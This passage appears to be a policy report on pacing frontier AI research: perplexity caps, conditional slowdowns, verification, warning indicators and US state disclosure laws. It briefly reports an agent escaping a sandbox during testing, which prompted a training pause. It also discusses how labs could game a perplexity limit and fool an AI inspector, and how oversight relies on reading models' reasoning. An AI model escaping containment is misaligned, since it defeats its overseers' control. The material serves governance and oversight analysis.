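Pachocki wants developers to commit to a common limit that they won't cross until they have, for example, a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He expects further transformative abilities as the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, falls to between 0.68 and 0.7 on OpenAI's measure, where lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two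 equally likely tokens.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which labs could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a sandbox, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A lab can therefore stop alone for a short time, but OpenAI gives that cost as a reason for shared rules.

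Unlike a cap on computing power, perplexity captures better algorithms as well as bigger training runs, and it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become too easy. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in a December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards models for finishing tasks. Kaplan also published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures.

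The first objection is well supported. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are ECI scores, the gap equals about 17 months of progress at the pace since early 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A cap at GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that time.

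Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, a cap would at most halve the pace of progress. It could slow progress by less than that, because labs would move people and chips to the kinds of training it didn't cover.

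*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a lab could game a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter "Z" assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick easily, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

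Comparing labs by their loss per token is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.4, the one that splits it into two tokens has a loss of 0.7 per token, and the one that splits it into three has a loss of 0.47. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix most of this problem.

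A cap also lets unused improvements pile up. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year during a one-year cap, a lab could use the whole gain as soon as the cap ended. By the usual conversion, its next model would score about 7 ECI points higher, which is more than five months of progress. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt a cap if a reasonable third party ran it, but they would prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well.

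### Slowing down only after a threshold

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose a conditional version of pacing. The government and the labs would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too risky and when to start moving chips and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers.

The threshold could be a rate of improvement or a specific event. Their examples include an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, or misaligned AI causing a certain amount of harm within a set period. They don't think the automation of AI research justifies such a slowdown yet. They want the plan ready because a sudden acceleration might leave no time to write one.

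This version should be easier for labs to accept, since the chips they take off research can earn money. If that raised the value of joint restraint in the payoff table from 6 to 7, a lab would not benefit from cheating as long as there was at least a 20 percent chance that the race was still going when its rival found out. The threshold was 40 percent before. If the race had a 20 percent chance of ending each month, inspectors would have about seven months to catch a cheater instead of four. However, a lab could move the chips back to research very quickly.

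### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback of a slowdown is lost benefits. A year at half speed would delay every later advance by six months, including any new treatments that depend on better models. Investors could also lose money. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Fist and colleagues reply that limiting the riskiest research need not slow the spread of existing AI, and that a lab under such limits might still improve its models much faster than labs do today. They also fear that without a plan, a frightened public would demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. How convincing these arguments are depends on whether the extra time would make AI safer, and nobody can guarantee that it would.

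**Less careful competitors** are a harder problem. If Chinese labs were three months behind and kept their present pace while American labs worked at half speed, they would catch up in six months. It would take them longer if much of their progress comes from copying American models, because there would be less to copy. A careless American lab that refused to join the slowdown could also catch up. This is why the July signatories asked for an international effort and Anthropic made its offer conditional on what others do. This answer works only if China's government and labs would take part.

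Fist and colleagues also call the term "pacing" vague, because it could cover anything from a reporting rule to a complete stop. Their thresholds and Pachocki's limit are attempts to make it more precise. Labs have not yet accepted a number for either, and people who support "pacing" in general may disagree once they see one.

### What inspectors would have to detect

The clearest violation of an agreement to slow down would be a large secret training run. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that chips and data have many legitimate uses. A big data centre is hard to conceal, but an outside observer can't easily tell what its chips are doing.

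Power meters could help verify an agreement to slow down by detecting pretraining, which usually uses more power than serving customers and produces large, coordinated peaks. Automated research would be much harder to detect with meters. Research agents run on existing models, so thousands of agents designing the next model might use power in much the same way as thousands answering customers. A lab could also disguise one kind of work as another, though this would take extra resources.

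Spot checks would give more detail. Inspectors would re-run a random sample of a data centre's jobs and compare the results with what the lab had declared. If they re-ran 1 percent of the jobs, they would almost certainly catch a violation spread over 1,000 jobs, but they would have a 63 percent chance of catching one spread over 100 jobs and about a 10 percent chance if it were spread over ten. Spot checks would not cover data centres the inspectors don't know about.

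To tell research agents from customers' agents, an inspector would probably need to read what the agents write, which labs and their customers want to keep secret. Fist and colleagues suggest a trusted AI inspector that would read the records, report only whether the lab had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. A lab might find ways to fool it. Better algorithms would be even harder to police, because researchers can discover some of them in small experiments and save them for later.

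By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of verification. An agreement among American labs could work without much new technology, because a law backed by audits, whistleblowers and the threat of prosecution might be enough to make them comply. An agreement with China could not rely on American courts. Fist and colleagues think verifying one with today's tools would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, and a shutdown would stop much of the ordinary use of AI along with the research.

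## What should policymakers watch?

The labs hold the data that would give governments the earliest warning, and US state laws on frontier AI don't require them to share it. The most useful figures would be how much of a lab's research budget goes to running agents, how much extra research each new model makes possible, and how far its private models are ahead of its public ones. Test scores, revenue and employment figures are easier to get, but they mostly show changes that happened months earlier.

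Policymakers need different figures for different decisions. A government needs to know whether research is speeding up before it decides whether to prepare for a slowdown. Decisions about security and access to models depend more on whether the leading lab is widening its lead. Competition authorities need to know whether a few companies are gaining lasting control of revenue and chips, and employment agencies need to know how well workers and employers are adjusting. The table lists eleven indicators in that order.

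| Indicator | Latest public reading | Change to watch for | Who has the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in general ability | About 15.5 ECI points a year since early 2024; Anthropic at 1.9 times its earlier pace | A pace that keeps rising over several releases | Outside testers; labs for unreleased models | Labs tune models to tests; one good release can look like a trend |
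| Research gain per ECI point | About 9%, probably too high | Above 15% (7% if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year) | Labs | Researchers misjudge their own productivity |
| Agents' share of research spending | None; their share of OpenAI's research compute rose 100-fold in six months | A quarter to a half of spending | Labs | Labs can relabel or waste agents' work |
| Compute's share of research spending | About 59% at Anthropic in 2025 | A rise that comes from agents | Labs; some company accounts | Chip prices and bigger experiments also change it |
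| AI's part in major research decisions | None; OpenAI says people still decide | Staff adopting AI recommendations unchanged | Labs | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Time from internal use to release | 6 weeks to partners, 15 weeks to the public, for Anthropic's Mythos-class models | Longer waits, or equal waits while progress speeds up | Labs | A lab can release a weaker version early |
| Lag between developers | 1 to 2 months from Google to Anthropic; about 3 for the best open-weight model | A lag that grows with each generation | Outside testers | Leaves out unreleased models |
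| Revenue concentration | Anthropic has 54% of its and OpenAI's combined run rate | One company staying ahead while its profit margin grows | Companies and investors | Companies count sales differently |
| Concentration of AI chips | Top five developers probably had under half of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 | Leaders buying up capacity that rivals could have rented | Chip makers and cloud companies | Rented and idle chips are hard to assign |
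| Companies reporting an effect on productivity or jobs | About 1 in 10 | 5 in 10 within a couple of years | Employers | Executives overlook small effects |
| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | 1.7%, from a rough model | A rise towards 4% | Employers | The estimate relied on ChatGPT's judgement |

### Is research speeding up?

A change in the pace of AI progress takes months to show up in public test scores. Suppose the best models normally score within 3 points of the trend on the ECI, and progress then doubles from 15.5 to 31 points a year. After three months, the best model would be about 4 points above the old trend, which could just be one good release. After six months, it would be nearly 8 points above, which would be much harder to attribute to one good release. By then, the labs would have made as much progress as they previously made in a year.

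Data from inside the labs could reveal a change sooner. Cunningham and colleagues name three unknowns that matter most: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing; how labs divide research spending among people, data, experiments and agents; and how much AI contributes directly, for instance its share of technical advances.

Agents' share of spending is especially informative because it offers a second way to estimate x, the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point. If a lab spends its money where it helps most, then

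x = γ × agents' share of research spending

γ measures the value of improving agents relative to running more of them. Research from 2023 implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, which means that one extra ECI point is worth as much as running 16 to 35 percent more agents. On the first calibration, self-sustaining acceleration requires x to exceed 0.15. Even with γ at 0.3, agents would have to account for about half of all research spending to reach that threshold. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold is 0.07, and about a quarter of research spending would be enough.

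These estimates are rough because γ combines two studies that covered different tasks and older models. But if agents accounted for only 3 percent of spending, x would be at most 0.009, about a tenth of what Anthropic's staff survey implies. Either the staff would be greatly overestimating their gains, or agents would be worth far more than labs pay for them. No lab has published the share of its spending that goes to agents, so outsiders can't tell how far the two estimates disagree.

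A lab could measure the gain more directly with a controlled trial, giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of its researchers a month before the rest. If the model scored 3 ECI points higher than the old one and the first group completed 20 percent more work of equal quality, the gain would be ln(1.2)/3, or about 6 percent per point. The effect on the whole lab's research would be smaller, because research also needs experiments. Labs may be reluctant to run such a trial because half of their researchers would have to wait a month for the new model.

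Compute's share of research spending is much easier to collect. Chan and colleagues, who propose 14 metrics for tracking research automation, point out that companies already keep these accounts for budgeting and tax. But changes in the share are hard to interpret. A lab that spends $4 billion on compute and $3 billion on everything else has a share of 57 percent. If it doubles its spending on compute to run more experiments, without automating anything, the share rises to 73 percent. If chip prices halve and it buys the same number, the share falls to 40 percent, even if agents have taken over most of the coding. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest also comparing the compute that runs models for staff with the compute that runs them for customers, since both should rise if the company is simply growing.

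Total research spending also needs to be adjusted for input prices. If a lab triples its spending while its inputs become a quarter cheaper on average, its research effort grows fourfold. The difference between threefold and fourfold growth could determine whether acceleration looks self-sustaining. No standard price index fits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't, so Cunningham and colleagues want labs to publish their own indexes.

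They also want the training compute of models released since 2024. Without those figures, outsiders can't easily distinguish better algorithms from bigger training runs.

A government may also want to know whether people still control the research. Chan and colleagues suggest that labs ask staff, each time they approve a large training run or a release, whether AI proposed the options, analysed them, or made a recommendation that the staff adopted almost unchanged. Labs could also check random samples of agents' code and analyses for defects and record whether a person had reviewed each sample. A larger role for AI in big decisions would be most worrying if defects were also becoming more common.

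### Is the leader pulling away?

Published estimates of how far one lab trails another compare released models, but labs do research with unreleased ones. Suppose a follower's public model is three months behind the leader's. If the leader's staff use a model four months ahead of its public one, and the follower's staff use one a month ahead, the lag between the models used for research is 3 + 4 − 1, or six months. A regulator would need to know both labs' release delays to calculate this lag.

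The delay by itself doesn't measure how much better the internal model is. Fist and colleagues want labs to disclose how differently their internal and public models perform on the same tests. A lab could make the difference look smaller by giving the internal model little time to work on each problem. Dates are harder to falsify because many employees know when they started using a model. It would make sense to ask for both the dates and the test results.

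A lead is most dangerous if it helps the leader pull further ahead, as it usually does in the most extreme runs of Sytsma's model for RAND. Suppose the leader is 2 ECI points ahead now and 3 points ahead in six months. If its speed advantage over its rival stays the same, the gap will be 4 points after a year and 5 after eighteen months. If the gap instead grows by half every six months, it will be 4.5 points and then 6.75. Because the scores are uncertain by a point or so, telling the two patterns apart would take at least eighteen months. Evidence about why the gap is growing, such as how much more research the leader's staff get done with its private model than with a rival's public one, could be available sooner.

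American disclosure rules would not show what most Chinese labs are doing internally. Anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model, but it may not be the developer's best. Fist and colleagues recommend that US intelligence agencies improve how they collect and analyze information on foreign AI development.

### Is advantage concentrating?

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, so that a monopoly scores 1. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the whole market, the score would have fallen from 0.58 at the end of 2025 to 0.50 in autumn 2026. This small drop doesn't show that Anthropic overtook OpenAI during that time. Policymakers can better judge whether a lead lasts by tracking how long one company stays in front and whether it can raise prices without losing customers.

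The cost of raising money is also worth watching, because investors can keep a trailing lab in the race. Cunningham and colleagues want better evidence on how this cost changes as models improve. Suppose a trailing lab normally sells 10 percent of its shares to raise $20 billion. If a rival's breakthrough halves the lab's value, the lab must sell about 20 percent to raise the same amount. If every breakthrough had that effect, trailing labs would eventually be unable to pay for enough chips. Share prices react to a breakthrough within days, long before the lab loses much revenue, but they also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

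Fist and colleagues recommend that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau track sales of American chips. Sales records would show who bought the chips but not who was renting them, so competition authorities would also need to see the large cloud contracts.

### Is the economy adjusting?

The executive survey that found no effect at nine in ten companies is large enough to detect fairly small changes. If it were a simple random sample of 5,000, the margin of error on "one in ten" would be less than one percentage point. Running the survey more often would help more than enlarging it, because an annual survey could miss a change for most of a year, while a quarterly one would limit the delay to a few months.

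Employment agencies would learn more from data on each occupation than from total employment. If AI halved the jobs in an occupation that employs 1 percent of workers, total employment would fall by at most half a percent, and job growth in other occupations could easily hide that loss. None of these figures would separate the effect of automated research from that of AI in general.

### What the law already requires

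California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a report on each new model and a safety framework that also covers how they use models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

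*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) gives the need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" as one reason for the law. But the law's disclosure rules don't require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast that research is speeding up, or how they divide their compute.

A company might mention automation in its risk summaries if it saw a danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A lab could double its research speed and gain a large lead over its rivals without creating such a risk.

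According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill made these summaries confidential and removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure rules. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly report on safety incidents, with the details anonymised.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster found in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the act requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. Fist and colleagues conclude that neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research, and that neither would have forced OpenAI to disclose the hacking incident it reported in July.

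New York may be able to require more information from AI labs without passing another law. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Whether the office could demand data on research automation would depend on the limits of that power. Labs will also have to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

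Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the other two laws but adds independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists risks from internal use among the subjects that a company's framework must cover. Like California's law, SB 315 focuses on catastrophic risk, not the pace of research. Auditors could make figures on automation more trustworthy, but only if a law first required labs to produce those figures.

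Chan and colleagues note that Europe's AI Act requires some disclosure of compute, although many frontier companies stopped publishing their pre-training compute in 2024. US companies have signed the Act's accompanying code of practice. Data on training compute would help Cunningham and colleagues estimate algorithmic efficiency, but it wouldn't show how much compute a lab gives to research agents.

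The US federal government once came closer to collecting such data. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act, which lets it demand information from industry, to gather private information about frontier AI development. That September it proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finalised it.

### Proposals to require more

OpenAI wants stricter rules than these. In September 2026 it wrote that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would let companies remove trade secrets from their public reports. Companies would also share measurements with the government, and certified outside assessors would check them.

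Such a law would need to define "recursive self-improvement" precisely, because OpenAI uses the term in two senses. In its June blueprint, OpenAI applies the term to AI accelerating AI development and sees early signs of it in today's systems. But in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's global affairs chief says that what agents do in research today is not recursive self-improvement (Lehane, 2026). The same lab could therefore report a lot of progress or none, depending on which sense it used.

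The labs' own safety thresholds are also hard to compare, because they measure different things. Anthropic has used a threshold of two years' worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in a single year. OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. Lehane wants governments to develop common measures.

*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of the blueprint, argues that the duties in the blueprint must be carried out in sequence and have unstated prerequisites. For example, a government can't compare labs' reports until it has chosen a measure and trained people to check it. OpenAI acknowledges part of the problem and recommends giving the government agency new duties gradually. But the blueprint would also override state laws on the same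 risks. If Congress overrode those laws before the new measurements were ready, governments could have less information than they do now.

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want labs to publish much of the same information voluntarily. This includes how much compute goes to AI-designed experiments, how often people step in, and what share of progress comes from better algorithms or data. They want legal requirements only for whistleblower protection and for disclosure about risk management, incidents and how companies intend their models to behave.

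A law requiring labs to report a few figures in confidence seems better for early warning than a voluntary system, because a lab could stop publishing a figure just as it became alarming, and some labs have published very little so far. The other figures could be published voluntarily, since a voluntary system could start immediately and adapt as research changes.

Two bills in Congress would partly address automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, comes closer to covering automation, because it would require a report if an internal model showed, "when unprompted", that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. A narrow reading of "when unprompted" could exclude most of the relevant cases, because researchers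 nearly always ask agents to do the work.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Some of these figures are valuable to competitors. Chan and colleagues rate a lab's compute breakdown and AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive because they reveal the lab's resources and strategy. They rate compute's share of research spending as only moderately sensitive because it reveals little about methods.

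One suggestion is that governments might publish only combined figures for the whole industry. With so few frontier labs, this would protect each lab's confidentiality less than it seems to. If the published average agent share for two labs of equal size is 20 percent, a lab with a share of 10 percent can work out that its rival's is 30 percent. Averages can also hide the most important changes, such as a large speed-up at one lab. A government would therefore need each lab's figures even if it published only the combined ones.

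Collecting those figures in one place creates a security risk, because a spy could learn about every leading lab from a single theft. Under California's law, only staff who need internal-use reports can see them. A government could reduce the risk further by collecting percentages and growth rates and leaving experimental results and code with the labs. Fist and colleagues think that frontier labs in the US and China are already familiar with most industry-wide technical measures, so publishing them would change little. Fist and colleagues would still keep some new breakthroughs secret.

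Disclosure could also affect the race between labs. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, labs can take less care when they know more about their own and one another's abilities. OpenAI argues instead that a lack of shared measurements could increase competitive pressure. Both effects are possible, because a lab might relax if it learned that its rival was slower than it feared, or hurry if it learned that the rival was faster. Confidential reporting avoids most of this problem, but it also keeps outside researchers from checking the government's conclusions.

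Some measures would burden labs more than others. A lab that spends billions on research can easily report how it spent the money. Tracking defects in agents' work takes more effort, because someone has to decide what counts as a defect and find out which parts AI wrote. Chan and colleagues also propose software that records how researchers spend their time, which would intrude on employees' privacy. Spending figures and release dates are the best place to start.

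Labs may misreport whatever they have to disclose. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could understate automation because it fears government intervention. A company selling shares may have an incentive to overstate it. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about following a safety framework, but these bans might not cover an inflated productivity figure. Governments could compare each lab's reports with its cloud bills, inspect some records and protect employees who expose false figures.

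### Who would check the figures?

In the US, the most likely body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year. The Institute for Progress had earlier proposed the same budget and a staff of 184, and the America First Policy Institute has recommended $50 million to $100 million. At API prices, $84 million would pay for a year of agent use by about 48 OpenAI researchers at the 90th percentile of usage.

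CAISI needs access to the labs as well as money. Fist and colleagues want it to station staff inside the labs, hire outside evaluators and report directly to a senior White House or cabinet official. Someone working in a lab could notice, well before a quarterly figure changed, that researchers had stopped checking agents' experiments. But staff who spend years there might become too sympathetic to the company, or hope to work for it later, so CAISI would need to rotate them and use outside evaluators.

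OpenAI proposes that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the lab could go ahead without penalty. The deadline would protect labs from slow officials, but it would also let Congress weaken the requirement without repealing it, by giving CAISI too few staff to finish on time.

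A check before public release would come too late, because the lab could already have used the model in its own research. OpenAI recognises this and proposes separate, periodic assessments of internal models and progress toward recursive self-improvement. These would be more useful for early warning than pre-release evaluations.

### Which indicators arrive too late?

Revenue shares, job losses and company surveys come too late to warn of a sudden acceleration in research, because they change only after customers adopt the models. They are still useful for decisions about competition and support for workers. The number of researchers a lab employs could be misleading. As Chan and colleagues explain, researchers may become more valuable while AI still can't do the work without them, so a lab might keep hiring until shortly before full automation.

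Tests of AI research skills provide early evidence, since a lab can run them before its staff start using a model. But their results are hard to translate into research speed, and models soon pass the easier tests. Trials with a new model and changes in agents' share of spending provide evidence later, but they are probably the best compromise because they measure actual research work before its effects appear in the economy.

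Measures of how much research AI has automated could understate the effect of automating the last task. Suppose research consists of 20 equally long tasks done in sequence, and AI learns to do 19 of them instantly. Research becomes 20 times as fast, but people still limit its pace. When AI learns the last task, the automated share rises only from 95 to 100 percent, but people no longer limit the pace at all. Policymakers should track which tasks still need people and how quickly AI is improving at them, as well as the percentage it has automated.

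Slow reporting adds to the delay. If research doubled in speed at the start of a quarter and the lab took two months after the quarter's end to file its report, the government would find out five months after the change. By then, the lab would have made as much progress as it used to make in ten months. With monthly reports filed within two weeks of the month's end, it would have made only three months' worth. The government could save more time by deciding in advance which readings would lead it to send in inspectors or demand more frequent reports.
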